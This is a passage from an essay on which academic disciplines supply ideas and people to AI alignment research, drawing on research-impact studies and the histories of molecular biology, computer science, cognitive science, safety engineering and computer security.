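| Comroe and Dripps | 10 advances in heart and lung medicine | 529 key articles | No 20-year limit | 62 per cent basic, 41 per cent without a clinical aim |
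| Grant and colleagues | 5 advances in newborn care | Highly cited papers | Four generations, usually about 17 years | 2 to 21 per cent basic |

Weak studies can still influence spending. British research councils increased their spending on basic research from £444 million in 1991/92 to £769 million in 1998/99. Grant, Green and Mason don't claim that Comroe and Dripps's study caused this, but they say that people often used its arguments, sometimes without naming it, to support such increases.

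### Counting only successes

All four studies started from things that worked, so they could estimate how often a success had drawn on a given kind of research. A funder needs to know how often that kind of research leads to a success. If S stands for success and D for a discipline, the two are related by

P(S | D) = P(D | S) × P(S) / P(D),

where P(D | S) is the discipline's share of successes and P(D) is its share of all attempts. A tally gives the first share but not the second. Suppose alignment researchers borrowed 40 ideas from economics, of which 4 worked, and 10 from biology, of which 2 worked. Economics would lead the tally by 4 to 2, although an idea from biology was twice as likely to succeed.

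The list of twelve alignment ideas also leaves out failures. It includes one success from biology, model organisms of misalignment. Biology might be a neglected source with a high success rate, or that one success might have followed dozens of failures.

Isenson acknowledged that his teams had studied only successes, but he argued that failures were extremely difficult to define. The Navaho missile never entered service, but it produced a lot of technology that was useful elsewhere. An experiment that disproves a hypothesis can also be as important as one that confirms it. *Corrigibility* is among the twelve alignment ideas because it made a problem precise, although it didn't solve the problem.

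This is a good reason to be careful about calling something a failure, but funders still need to know how many attempts there were. They can record every project first and argue later about which ones succeeded. Army researchers missed an opportunity to do this when they returned to Hindsight four decades later. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew policy lessons from the histories of the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter and the Stinger and Javelin missiles, all of which had entered service.

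### Treating every event as equal

The transistor changed how engineers built computers, radios and weapons, but a count of events gives it no more weight than a minor improvement to a missile part. Isenson reported that undirected research rarely contributed directly to a weapon but was comparatively valuable when it did, as in solid-state electronics and nuclear weapons. If two of the 710 events came from undirected science and each was worth 200 times as much as each of the other events, undirected science would deserve 36 per cent of the credit rather than 0.3 per cent.

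Hindsight's defenders can reply that nobody knows the right weights. Sherwin and Isenson found that new weapons improved mainly through the combined effect of many innovations, only 10 per cent of which existed when engineers designed the earlier system. Credit for a combined effect is hard to divide. A guided missile needs both propellant and guidance to be useful, so if we value each by what we would lose without it, each is worth the whole missile. Many events also contributed to more than one weapon. The project's staff had planned to produce an index of research value against cost, but they never found a satisfactory one, and the department discontinued that part of the work.

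A simple tally of alignment ideas counts RLHF and cooperation by provability logic as one idea each, though only RLHF is in wide use. Weighting ideas by current use would favour statistics and machine learning over logic. But it would also reward whatever companies found convenient and undervalue theoretical work meant for systems that don't exist yet. A tally can at least report its results under several sets of weights, so readers can see whether the ranking of disciplines changes.

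### Past credit and the next grant

Hindsight's data show that shares of past credit are of little use to a funder. Universities, industry and military laboratories each accounted for a share of events within a few percentage points of their share of applied research money. Isenson concluded that no type of organisation was significantly more efficient than the others. A funder who divided the next budget by past credit would therefore have roughly reproduced the previous budget.

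Even an accurate measure of efficiency would be an average over all past spending. The next grant might achieve much less than that average if the best projects already have money, or much more if a laboratory needs only one more instrument to run an experiment. Isenson thought his findings tended to refute any simple or linear relationship between the cost of research and its value.

Tallies of alignment ideas by discipline usually lack even budget figures. Computer scientists were first authors on three of the six ideas from 2016 on, but if about half of alignment researchers trained in computer science, that share would only reflect their numbers. We would need to know how many researchers came from each discipline to calculate even the average number of ideas per researcher.

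A tally can also miss what a field contributes by training people. Of the contributors Hindsight's teams identified and had details for, about 92 per cent held degrees in science or engineering. Isenson saw this training as a major benefit of undirected university research, but his count of events did not include it. Cutting undirected research because of the 0.3 per cent figure might eventually have reduced the supply of people who did the other 99.7 per cent. The alignment tally has a similar problem with philosophy, which supplied none of the six concepts from 2016 on, although Askell, who helped develop Constitutional AI, trained in philosophy.

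### Following research forwards

A study can avoid some of these faults by starting with research instead of successes. In work published alongside Grant and colleagues' report, Steve Hanney and colleagues tried to trace what had come of biomedical research from 20 years earlier. The exercise was preliminary, but the method can include projects that led nowhere. It also gives the number of attempts, which a search backwards from successes cannot.

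An alignment funder could do the same with every project it supported in a given year, recording each one's discipline, cost and later use, whether or not it led to a paper. The Alignment Project's first grants would be a good place to start. Researchers would still have to decide what counts as use and how long to wait before measuring it, and 20 years is too long for anyone choosing alignment grants now. They could also estimate what additional money would achieve by looking separately at the projects that barely won funding, since these are most like the ones a slightly larger budget would add.

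## How did other young sciences' feeder disciplines change as they matured?

Researchers trained in other subjects started molecular biology, computer science and cognitive science. Most later molecular biologists and computer scientists trained in their own field, whereas psychologists came to dominate cognitive science.

### Molecular biology

Molecular biologists explain heredity and other life processes through the structure of large molecules, especially DNA and proteins. In 1936 the geneticist Hermann Muller wrote of inheritance that "the physicist, as well as the chemist, must step in". Several famous physicists took up the question over the next decade, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology*.

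Max Delbrück had already started moving from physics to biology. Hayes (1993), in *Max Ludwig Henning Delbrück*, traces the change to the physicist Niels Bohr. Physicists can describe light as a wave or as particles, but not as both at once. Bohr wondered whether observing an organism as a living thing might similarly rule out observing it as a collection of molecules. Delbrück, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics and had never studied chemistry, took a job in Berlin partly to be near biologists.

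In 1937 the physicist Max Delbrück went to the California Institute of Technology to learn fruit-fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group, but he found its jargon too hard to learn in a reasonable time. Emory Ellis, also at the institute, was using simple equipment to study phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. About half an hour after a phage infects a bacterium, the cell bursts and releases a hundred or more new phages. A physicist could begin counting them almost at once, and within two years Delbrück and Ellis had published methods that other phage researchers relied on.

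Delbrück's main import was a quantitative style of experiment. In the early 1940s, he and Salvador Luria, who had trained in medicine, asked whether contact with a phage makes bacteria resistant to it or whether some bacteria have already mutated. Luria proposed growing many separate cultures, each from a few cells, and then exposing them all to the phage. If contact causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving, so the number of survivors should vary between cultures only as much as in random sampling, with a variance about equal to the mean. If mutations happen while the cultures grow, a cell that mutates ten divisions before the test leaves 1,024 resistant descendants, while one that mutates one division before leaves two, so a few cultures should have far more survivors than the rest. Delbrück supplied the full mathematical theory two weeks after hearing the idea,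 and the experiments showed the wide variation expected from mutation.

He also made phage research easy to join. He got researchers to agree to concentrate on seven phages that all infect the same strain of bacterium, so that laboratories could compare results. In 1945 he started a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory in New York State. The entry test for the first course covered multiplying and dividing large numbers, elementary calculus and exponential functions. Of the about 130 people who took the first ten courses, at least 30 became recognised phage workers or bacterial geneticists.

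Until 1953, about as many recruits to phage research came from the physical sciences as from the biological sciences, Hayes reports, citing *The development of a scientific specialty* (Mullins, 1972). Later recruits could learn the subject from established phage researchers and their students. James Watson, who had studied biology, became Luria's doctoral student in 1947. *Blue Skies and Bench Space* claims that virtually every teacher-student lineage in American molecular biology goes back to Delbrück, Luria or their colleague Alfred Hershey.

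The sociologist Nicholas Mullins developed this history into a general model, summarised in Harvey's *Social Research Glossary* (2012). In this model, scattered scientists come to see a problem in a similar new way, then begin to communicate in twos and threes. Clusters form around a few leaders who take students. A cluster becomes a specialty once it has a regular way of training people and recruiting them for its own posts, but most groups never get this far. Harvey points out that Mullins gave only a few unsystematic examples to show that the model applies elsewhere.

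The phage group's success also depended on money. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for Delbrück's move to the United States and later paid half his salary at Vanderbilt University so that he could spend half his time on biology. Warren Weaver, who directed the foundation's natural sciences section, used the term "molecular biology" in 1938 for a broad programme built around new instruments. Funding and scientific opportunities arrived together, as they did in alignment around 2016, so we can't judge from the physicists' arrival how much biology needed them.

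#### How much did the physicists contribute?

How much credit physics deserves for molecular biology depends on who counts as a physicist. *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (Olby, 1990) lists the training of eleven founders. Francis Crick, Delbrück and Maurice Wilkins trained in physics, while William Astbury, Rosalind Franklin and Linus Pauling trained in both physics and chemistry. The other five came from chemistry, medicine or biology. Physics supplied 27 per cent of the founders if only the first three count as physicists, and 55 per cent if the next three do too. Olby adds that only the physicists who immersed themselves in biology had a major influence.

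Biochemists have complained that this history minimises or ignores them. They supplied techniques for separating mixtures, sequencing large molecules and tracing labelled substances through cells. Olby agrees that these were invaluable. He thinks physics made its most important contribution through X-ray crystallography, itself a hybrid, and that the field's language comes more from chemistry and biology than from physics.

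The phage group's distance from biochemistry had a drawback. In 1944 Oswald Avery and his colleagues published good chemical evidence that DNA carries a hereditary trait from one bacterium to another. Delbrück had read a letter about this work the year before, but neither he nor Luria saw how important it was. Luria later said that they were "not thinking biochemically" and had been reacting, partly unconsciously, against the subject. Hayes gives other reasons: the effect seemed to occur in only one species, and most scientists thought DNA too repetitive to carry complex information. In 1952 Hershey, a member of the group, and Martha Chase labelled the DNA and protein of phages with radioactive phosphorus and sulphur, and found that the DNA entered the cell while most of the protein stayed outside.

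Historians also disagree about why physicists moved into biology. Gunther Stent, a member of the phage group, said an important motive was the hope of finding new laws of physics in living things, but Olby thinks this motivated only Delbrück and Stent himself. Many accounts credit Erwin Schrödinger's book *What Is Life?* (1944) with drawing physicists into the field. The historian Edward Yoxen argued that people attributed this importance to the book afterwards, because readers at the time thought it was chiefly about whether life obeys the second law of thermodynamics.

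Physicists' prestige may have mattered as much to molecular biology as their methods. Pnina Abir-Am described physicists as members of a high-status field who invaded a low-status one with their instruments. Olby accepts that status played a part but rejects her suggestion that the work lacked biological thinking. Keller (1990), in *Physics and the emergence of molecular biology*, treats the relationship as political as well as intellectual, with biologists borrowing some of physics's authority along with its methods. If these accounts are right, the physicists John Wentworth wants to recruit would need similar authority from alignment researchers and funders to repeat this success.

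### Computer science

The founders of computer science trained in other fields because there were no degrees in it yet. Alan Turing and other logicians had defined computation, electrical engineers built the machines, and applied mathematicians needed them for calculation. Claude Shannon's 1937 master's thesis had already connected logic with engineering by showing that the algebra of true and false statements also describes circuits made of switches.

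Universities took another 25 years to give the subject its own departments. Purdue opened the first computer science department in the United States in 1962 under Samuel Conte, and Stanford opened one in 1965 under George Forsythe. Both were mathematicians who worked on numerical analysis, the study of how to calculate approximate solutions to equations. American universities also awarded their first doctorates in computer science in 1965.

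The training of Turing Award winners gives a rough measure of how computer science's feeder disciplines changed. Eleven people won the award, the field's best-known prize, between 1966 and 1975, and none had a doctorate in computer science. Five had doctorates in mathematics, and the others included a physicist, a mechanical engineer and a political scientist. Of the sixteen winners from 2010 to 2019, eight had doctorates in computer science and a ninth, Geoffrey Hinton, had one in artificial intelligence. The rest included people trained in electrical engineering, mathematics and biophysics. Juries often reward work decades after its publication, so the change appears later among winners than it would among new researchers.

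Degree figures from the US National Center for Education Statistics show the timing better. American universities awarded 128 doctorates in computer and information sciences in 1970–71 and 244 in 1975–76. The number stayed nearly flat until 1984–85, when it was 248, then rose to 676 by 1990–91. Between 1975–76 and 1984–85, bachelor's degrees rose about sevenfold, from 5,652 to about 39,000, so there were far more students but hardly any more new doctorates each year who could teach them. In 1980, computer science department heads meeting at Snowbird, Utah, warned that there were too few new doctorates to fill the vacancies.

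Computer science had its own doctorates from 1965 but could not train enough of its own staff until at least 1980. Even a field that knows what to teach still depends on feeder disciplines if it has too few qualified supervisors, a shortage MATS also found in alignment.

The mathematics that computer scientists needed also changed. Early departments gave numerical analysis a central place. In 1980, Anthony Ralston and Mary Shaw argued that a recent model curriculum had neglected mathematics, and that students needed discrete mathematics (the study of separate objects such as networks and logical formulas) at least as much as calculus. A tally of feeder disciplines would list mathematics in both 1965 and 1980, but a recruiter looking for a specialist in networks could not simply have hired another numerical analyst.

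Computer scientists kept borrowing ideas from other fields after they had begun training their own successors. In the 1980s, some worked with psychologists on how people use computers. In 1999, the computer scientists Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen applied mechanism design, the branch of economics that designs rules for self-interested participants, to computer networks. Their work increased the influence of economics on computer science without bringing economists into the field.

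### Cognitive science

Cognitive science began with a plan to unite several disciplines. Its founders believed that thinking is a kind of computation and that people from different fields could study it together. A 1978 report for the Sloan Foundation, which funded much of the early work, drew psychology, linguistics, computer science, philosophy, anthropology and neuroscience as the corners of a hexagon. Psychologists brought experiments on memory and attention, computer scientists wrote programs that served as theories of thought, and linguists brought formal grammars.

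Forty years later, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019), in *What happened to cognitive science?*, tested whether the union had happened. They used four indicators:

- the departments of the authors of more than 1,000 articles in the journal *Cognitive Science*
- the journals that *Cognitive Science* cited and was cited by, in 2000, 2007 and 2014
- the subjects in which the staff of cognitive science departments had taken their doctorates
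- the courses that North American universities required for an undergraduate degree in the field.

Psychology dominated both the authors' departments and the citations, whereas an equal union of six disciplines would have given each about 17 per cent of the authors. The undergraduate courses had very little in common. Núñez and colleagues concluded that psychology had largely absorbed the field and that the disciplines had worked side by side without ever becoming one coherent science.

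An author's department is an imperfect record of training, since a linguist can work in a psychology department. Data from a single journal also leave out people who stopped publishing in it. But Christian Schunn, Kevin Crowley and Takeshi Okada (1998) had already found an unequal mix when they looked at training and research methods as well as departments, although in their results computer science and psychology dominated together.

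Computer scientists probably left cognitive science because they had a better alternative. AI researchers founded their own American society in 1979, and as their programs became useful, they had less reason to compare those programs with human thought. Neuroscientists gained their own expensive tools with brain imaging and set up a separate society for cognitive neuroscience in the 1990s. The founders of cognitive science had wanted to study intelligence in people, animals and machines, but cognitive scientists now study people almost exclusively, so their work fits most naturally within psychology.

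*Topics in Cognitive Science* published a set of replies the same year. Most criticize the standard of success more than the data. *Missing the Forest for the Trees* accepts that the account may be accurate but argues that the field is thriving on a path its founders did not expect. McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019) also call the field thriving in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'* and say that the criteria don't reflect what it is like. The psychologist Gentner (2019) rejects the demand for one cohesive theory in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, and Bender (2019) also defends variety in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*.

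Two replies defend the field's prospects more directly. In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?* (2019), Schunn, who had made the earlier count, considers it premature to announce the end of cognitive science. In *Becoming cognitive science* (2019), Goldstone argues that the field does have a coherent subject, namely agents that use knowledge to achieve their goals. This could be true even if the field consisted almost entirely of psychologists rather than drawing equally on the disciplines its founders chose.

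In a later reply, the linguist Matthew Goldrick accepts that psychology dominates but thinks that bringing in more people from other disciplines would not fix the cause, which he believes is a narrow view of how to study the mind. If he is right, a journal could publish more linguists and philosophers and still expect them to work like experimental psychologists. An alignment funder could make the same mistake by recruiting philosophers and then judging them only by their experiments on language models.

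### How the mix of disciplines changes

| | Molecular biology | Computer science | Cognitive science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early entrants | Physicists, chemists, biologists, physicians | Mathematicians, electrical engineers | Psychologists, computer scientists, linguists and others |
| What they brought | Quantitative experiments, X-ray methods, chemical techniques, genetics | Logic, numerical analysis, circuit design | Experiments, programs as theories, formal grammars |
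| Later entrants | Students of the founders, then computer scientists | Holders of its own doctorates | Mostly psychologists |
| When the mix changed | From the 1950s | Mainly from the 1970s to the 1990s | By the 2010s |
| Likely reasons | Courses and laboratories that trained successors | Growing student numbers and its own degrees | Other disciplines left for their own societies |

In all three fields, the founders used tools they already had. Delbrück could calculate the statistics of bacterial resistance because he was a theoretical physicist, and Forsythe could build a department around numerical analysis because he was already an expert in it. The early mix of disciplines therefore reflects both what the new problems required and what the founders happened to know.

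Once a field trains its own people, the share of new entrants who come from feeder disciplines can fall even if just as many arrive. Suppose 20 outsiders enter each year while the field's own graduates rise from 5 a year to 80. The outsiders' share of new entrants falls from 80 to 20 per cent, although each outsider may be as useful as before. A forecast that assumed the early shares would continue would be badly wrong, but it would also be wrong to conclude that the field no longer needed outsiders.

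Researchers can also stop associating an imported method with the discipline it came from. *Phosphorus-32 in the Phage Group* (Creager, 2009) describes how radioisotopes, which came to biology from nuclear physics, became essential tools in life science after the Second World War. A biologist who used them in 1960 did not need a physics degree, so a tally of researchers' training would have missed the method's origin in physics. Likewise, most engineers who use RLHF would call the work machine learning, although its model of how people choose between options came from statistics.

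Such a method may still need specialists from its source field when it breaks down. A biologist can follow a standard protocol for labelling DNA and be unable to tell why the results look wrong. If so, falling recruitment from physics would cause problems only when protocols failed or someone needed a new one.

Molecular biology also shows that a field can train new researchers without separating from neighbouring fields. In 1990, Olby found that it had no societies of its own and that most university departments with its name were attempts to combine existing subjects. One biochemist called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence". Crick said he called himself a molecular biologist because he was tired of explaining that he was a mixture of crystallographer, biophysicist, biochemist and geneticist. A tally by job title could have placed the same person in any of these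 five disciplines.

### What it costs to change fields

In 1937, decades of accumulated knowledge and terminology kept Delbrück out of fruit-fly genetics, but he was able to enter phage research. If entry becomes harder as knowledge accumulates, outsiders should find mature fields less rewarding than young ones.

Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this cost in *The pivot penalty in research*, published in *Nature*. They studied about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2020, along with US patents. For each researcher, they compared the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the researcher's work over the previous three years. The size of the pivot is

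pivot = 1 − cos(new references, earlier references),

where each set of references is a list of how often the researcher cited each journal, and the cosine measures how similar the two lists are. A score of 0 means the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 means no journals in common. Someone who used to cite journals A and B equally, and now cites B and C equally, scores 0.5.

A paper counted as high-impact if its citations put it in the top 5 per cent for its field and year. In 2020, researchers who made the smallest pivots wrote a high-impact paper 7.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.2 per cent for those who made the largest. The pattern appeared in nearly every field and in patents, and it strengthened over five decades. It also held across career stages and in teams, so joining experienced colleagues is unlikely to remove a newcomer's disadvantage entirely.

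People who change direction may do so because their earlier work was going badly, which would make pivots look worse than they are. Hill and colleagues addressed this by studying events that researchers did not choose. When a journal retracted a paper by someone else, researchers who had built on that paper tended to move further from their old subject, and their new work had less impact. The COVID-19 pandemic also led many researchers to study one new problem. Papers about it attracted many citations, but those by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work did worse.

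These results show an average loss to the researcher, which differs from the value of a recruit to the new field. Citations may understate the value of an unfamiliar method until others learn to use it. The score also rises when someone applies an old skill to a new subject, because the references change even if the skill doesn't. A neuroscientist who applied sparse coding to language models would count as having made a large pivot. A very young field also has few experienced insiders, so a funder can often choose only among newcomers.

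The penalty should therefore matter more for alignment as the supply of experienced researchers grows. It is also a reason to be cautious about 80,000 Hours' claim that exceptional people can move into AI safety in under a year. They may well be able to start that soon, but the average researcher who moves far from their previous field produces less influential work than one who stays close to it. Delbrück made such moves easier with a short course, standard materials and an experienced partner. A programme that wants physicists or economists could copy those measures without knowing which discipline will prove most useful.

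### Does Kuhn's "preparadigmatic" stage describe alignment?

Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic, a term from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). A paradigm, in this sense, is an achievement that a scientific community accepts as a model of which problems to study and what a good solution looks like. In fields without one, such as Kuhn's example of the study of light before Newton, rival schools start from different foundations, and scientists can't agree which facts are important. Once a field has a paradigm, most of its scientists do what Kuhn called normal science, solving puzzles that the paradigm defines. Students can then learn from textbooks instead of from the arguments between schools.

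The description fits alignment's disagreements about its aims. Readers of alignment research have often had to know which researcher or laboratory a paper came from to tell what sort of result it offers and why it matters, while someone trained in complexity theory can usually tell this from a paper in that field, whoever wrote it. The dispute between defenders of agent foundations and defenders of experiments is also partly about what would count as progress.

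Kuhn's description of pre-paradigm science fits much of the daily work in alignment less well. People who train reward models or sparse autoencoders share software, methods and ways of measuring improvement, most of them from machine learning. They can do work much like normal science, though critics doubt that their puzzles are the important ones. Kuhn was also describing sciences that explain natural phenomena. Alignment researchers want to make machines behave as intended, which is closer to engineering or medicine, where people can make progress with several theories at once. Agreeing on a single paradigm too early could commit alignment researchers to the wrong definition of the problem.

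Molecular biology doesn't follow Kuhn's scheme closely either. Olby accepts that something like a revolution took place, since biologists went from attributing heredity to proteins to attributing it to DNA within about two decades. But he finds little evidence that researchers before and after the change held views too different to compare. They all looked for ordinary chemical and physical explanations. Harvey finds that Mullins's stages match Kuhn's only in part. So even if alignment is preparadigmatic, its feeder disciplines could change without the kind of revolution Kuhn described.

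Kuhn thought that people who invent a new paradigm are almost always very young or very new to the field. This is compatible with the pivot penalty, because Hill and colleagues measured the chance of reaching the top 5 per cent, which in a large field includes thousands of papers a year. Newcomers could be less likely to reach that group and still produce a high proportion of the few ideas that reorganise a field. If so, a funder would be justified in making a small number of long-term grants to outsiders, but would still not know which disciplines they should come from.

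The range of feeder disciplines narrowed differently in each field as it matured. Computer science recruited a growing share of its people from its own doctoral programmes but kept importing concepts from other fields. Cognitive science narrowed towards psychology without agreeing on what to teach undergraduates, so a narrow range of recruits need not mean that a field has found a paradigm. Similarly, if machine learning graduates came to fill almost every alignment post, that would not by itself show that researchers agreed on what the problem is.

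The range of disciplines feeding molecular biology narrowed and then widened again. In 1968 Stent predicted the field's decline and expected students of the nervous system to lead biology instead. Within a few years, biologists had learned to cut and join genes. Later they could read long stretches of DNA quickly, and then needed people who could search enormous collections of sequences. The team that published the search program BLAST in 1990 included Stephen Altschul, who had trained in mathematics, and the computer scientists Webb Miller and Eugene Myers. A tally of the phage group's recruits up to 1953 would have included physicists and biologists in roughly equal numbers, and no computer scientists.

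## Are safety and security fields a better guide than the sciences?

Alignment researchers, unlike molecular biologists and cognitive scientists, want to give a technology a property it may lack. So do safety engineers, who try to stop factories and aircraft from killing people, and computer security specialists, who try to keep systems working properly under attack. Both fields began as technical subjects and later took in disciplines that study people and organisations. If alignment does the same, machine learning's share of past ideas will be a poor guide to what the field needs next.

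### Three ages of industrial safety

Andrew Hale and Jan Hovden divided the history of industrial safety into three ages in "Management and Culture" (1998). In the first, specialists looked for technical causes of accidents, so they put guards on machines and tried to stop boilers exploding. In the second, they studied human factors, or how people perceive, decide and make mistakes at work. In the third, they turned to management and to safety culture, the shared habits and beliefs that affect how seriously an organisation's members take danger.

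Accidents prompted many of these changes. In 1830, the US government gave its first scientific research contract to Philadelphia's Franklin Institute to find out why steamboat boilers kept exploding, according to the encyclopedia article *Safety Engineering*. Human factors gained prominence after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open while a control panel light suggested it had closed, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. International investigators introduced the term "safety culture" after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Hollnagel (2010) also marks the 2003 loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* on a timeline of the ages, but that accident can't have started the third age, because Hale and Hovden had named it five years earlier.

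The literature supports the last step better than the earlier ones. *Occupational safety, safety management, culture* reports that between 1990 and 2010 researchers published only three new models of how workplace accidents happen but paid a lot of attention to management and culture. Swuste, van Gulijk and colleagues (2015), in *Developments in the Safety Science Domain and in Safety Management*, describe a less orderly history for the period up to 1979. From the early twentieth century, the American "Safety First" movement blamed accidents on workers' unsafe acts, and companies responded by selecting and training workers more carefully. This psychological approach dominated until long after the Second World War.

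Meanwhile, engineers developed their own methods for newer and more dangerous industries. In chemical plants they worked on loss prevention, which mostly meant keeping chemicals inside the pipes. In aerospace and nuclear power they estimated how likely parts of a system were to fail. So psychology led in ordinary workplaces while engineering led in process plants, and a single sequence from technology to human factors doesn't describe either well.

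One accident could also create work for several disciplines. The 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, which killed 28 workers, gave reason for both more physics and more study of organisations. Few people understood how a cloud of vapour could explode so destructively, and the disaster led to a great deal of technical research on the question. Swuste and colleagues found the official report surprisingly mild about the plant's management, but other writers blamed very low standards of safety management and the priority given to production.

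Organisational explanations of accidents appeared well before the third age. The report on the 1957 fire at the Windscale reactor in England traced operators' errors to missing documentation and other organisational failings, as Nuclear Engineering International recounts. For one delicate procedure, the physicist in charge had only a memo of fewer than a hundred words. In 1976 the sociologist Barry Turner compared three British disasters, including the collapse of a coal tip onto the village of Aberfan, and found that the organisations involved had great difficulty recognising warning signs. He later extended the study to 84 accident reports.

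#### Did safety need the third age?

Specialists could have turned to management and culture because those topics were fashionable, so the sequence alone doesn't show that the field needed the change. Reason (1997) offers better evidence from aviation. In 1995, a passenger's chance of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 on the worst airlines to 1 in 11 million on the best, a 42-fold difference. Airlines fly broadly similar aircraft, and Reason credits safety culture with most of the gap. But the comparison uses only the extremes, and a single crash can sharply raise the measured risk of an airline with few flights. National and company resources also differ, as Reason acknowledges. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Safety Culture and Management* likewise says that similar firms often have different safety records, but it adds that safety culture is not yet very well defined.

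Even if culture matters, hiring experts on it may not help. Glendon and Stanton argue in *Perspectives on Safety Culture* that managers who try to change a culture quickly are likely to fail if it grows out of its members' everyday understandings. In that case, the new discipline could not yet meet the need, even though the need would be real.

Nancy Leveson's *Safety III* (2020) argues against a single account of how people handle safety. She is criticising Erik Hollnagel's description of conventional safety work, which he calls "Safety-I", but her objection also applies to the three ages. She argues that protecting workers and making engineered systems safe are almost totally different fields, with different histories in each industry. Aerospace and defence engineers have analysed whole systems, including their operators, since the 1950s. Leveson is promoting her own version of that approach,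 but Swuste and colleagues also found that occupational and process safety developed largely independently. Many industries may still have added the study of management late, but her criticism suggests that when they did so depended on how dangerous and complex their systems were.

The sequence can also reverse. Sidney Dekker warned in 2014 that pressures were again encouraging companies to treat workers as a problem to control. ARPANSA, the Australian radiation regulator, has added a further stage. Its *Safety management practices have changed significantly over time* recommends a "holistic" approach and criticizes people in earlier ages for blaming either the last person in the chain or a "poor safety culture" without explaining how that culture arose.

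### How computer security came to study users and incentives

Early computer security specialists used mathematics for encryption and for formal rules about who could read which file, and systems engineering to build machines that enforced those rules. By the late 1990s anyone could get strong encryption for email. In *Why Johnny Can't Encrypt*, Whitten and Tygar (1999) asked whether ordinary people could use it.

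"Why Johnny Can't Encrypt" tested PGP 5.0, an encryption program with a good interface by the usual standards. PGP gives each person a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message to them, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. Twelve experienced email users, none of whom could explain this system beforehand, played the coordinator of a political campaign. They had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues in signed and encrypted email. The experimenters replied as those colleagues and, when a message went wrong, complained as a real recipient might.

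Four of the twelve participants succeeded. Three sent the secret unencrypted, and one of them seemed to think the program had encrypted it automatically. Seven encrypted messages with their own public keys, so their colleagues couldn't read the messages, and another participant generated a set of keys for each colleague.

With only twelve participants, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 65 per cent. Whitten and Tygar tested only PGP 5.0, so the experiment can't separate the faults of its interface from the difficulty of public keys in general. Later evidence suggests that the problem went beyond PGP 5.0. BuzzFeed News reported that nine pairs failed in a test of Mailvelope, a newer encryption tool, and that only one of those pairs even managed to exchange public keys.

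Whitten and Tygar concluded that security needs its own standard of usability, because people want to send email rather than manage encryption keys, and because nobody can make a leaked secret private again. A good interface designer could not have met that standard without also knowing which mistakes were dangerous.

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology. His first example is fraud at cash machines. When a customer disputed a withdrawal, American banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and suffered epidemics of fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks. Countries differ in other ways too, but better encryption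 would not have given the European banks a reason to use it well.

Anderson explained insecure software in a similar way. A program becomes more valuable as more people use it, and users find it costly to switch, so the first company to build a large market tends to keep it. Careful security delays the product and makes work harder for the outside developers the company needs to attract. It is therefore rational for the company to sell first and fix the problems later, while its customers bear much of the cost.

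Security economics grew quickly from there. Anderson worked with the economist Hal Varian at Berkeley, and they held the first workshop on the subject in June 2002. A decade later, in *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) counted more than 100 active researchers. In their survey of the new field, *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore wrote that incentives were becoming as important as technical design for a system's dependability. Both were computer scientists at Cambridge, so this judgement came from within the original discipline as well as from economists.

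### What the older disciplines went on contributing

Much of the early method for studying safety management came from engineering. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission published the Management Oversight and Risk Tree, a technique for auditing how an organisation controls its risks. It consists of fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to trace a failure back to the combinations of events that could cause it, but its branches also cover supervision and management. Someone tallying work by discipline could therefore classify it as engineering or management.

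Anderson's case for economics also relied on an idea from reliability engineering. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one bug. A government defender with 10 million hours will find a share of the bugs equal to

1 − e^(−10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000) ≈ 1 per cent,

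or about 10,000 of them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10 per cent, which would require ten times as much testing.) The defender is therefore very unlikely to have fixed the one bug that the attacker knows. Some of the remedies Anderson considers are purely technical, such as a compiler that removes a whole type of bug at once, or a security-critical core small enough to check thoroughly.

Mathematicians also continued to find new problems in encryption. A large quantum computer could break the common public-key methods, and in 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first replacements, which use different mathematics. Ordinary people eventually got strong encryption, though mostly in messaging apps. WhatsApp finished adding it for about a billion people in 2016, using a protocol that manages the keys for them. This work required cryptographers and engineers as well as attention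 to users, and users must trust the company to hand out the right keys.

These histories only partly support the idea that a field takes in new disciplines once its earlier problems are under control. Whitten and Tygar's work fits, because good encryption had left the user as the weak point. But economists joined while software was still full of bugs, and others began to blame management while engineers were still learning how vapour clouds explode. An alignment funder therefore has no reason to wait for the machine learning problems to be solved before supporting research on users or incentives.

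### The reference class problem

A forecaster who relies on other fields has to decide which ones are comparable. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that we can classify the same event in several ways, and that its probability can change with the classification. For example, a 60-year-old who smokes and runs marathons can be classed with smokers or with marathon runners, and the two groups have different death rates. Neither rate gives the risk for people who do both.

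Philosophers usually treat the reference class problem as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Hájek argues that versions of it also affect other accounts, including the view that probability is a person's degree of belief. So a funder who calls a forecast a judgement instead of a statistic still needs a reason to base it on one set of cases rather than another.

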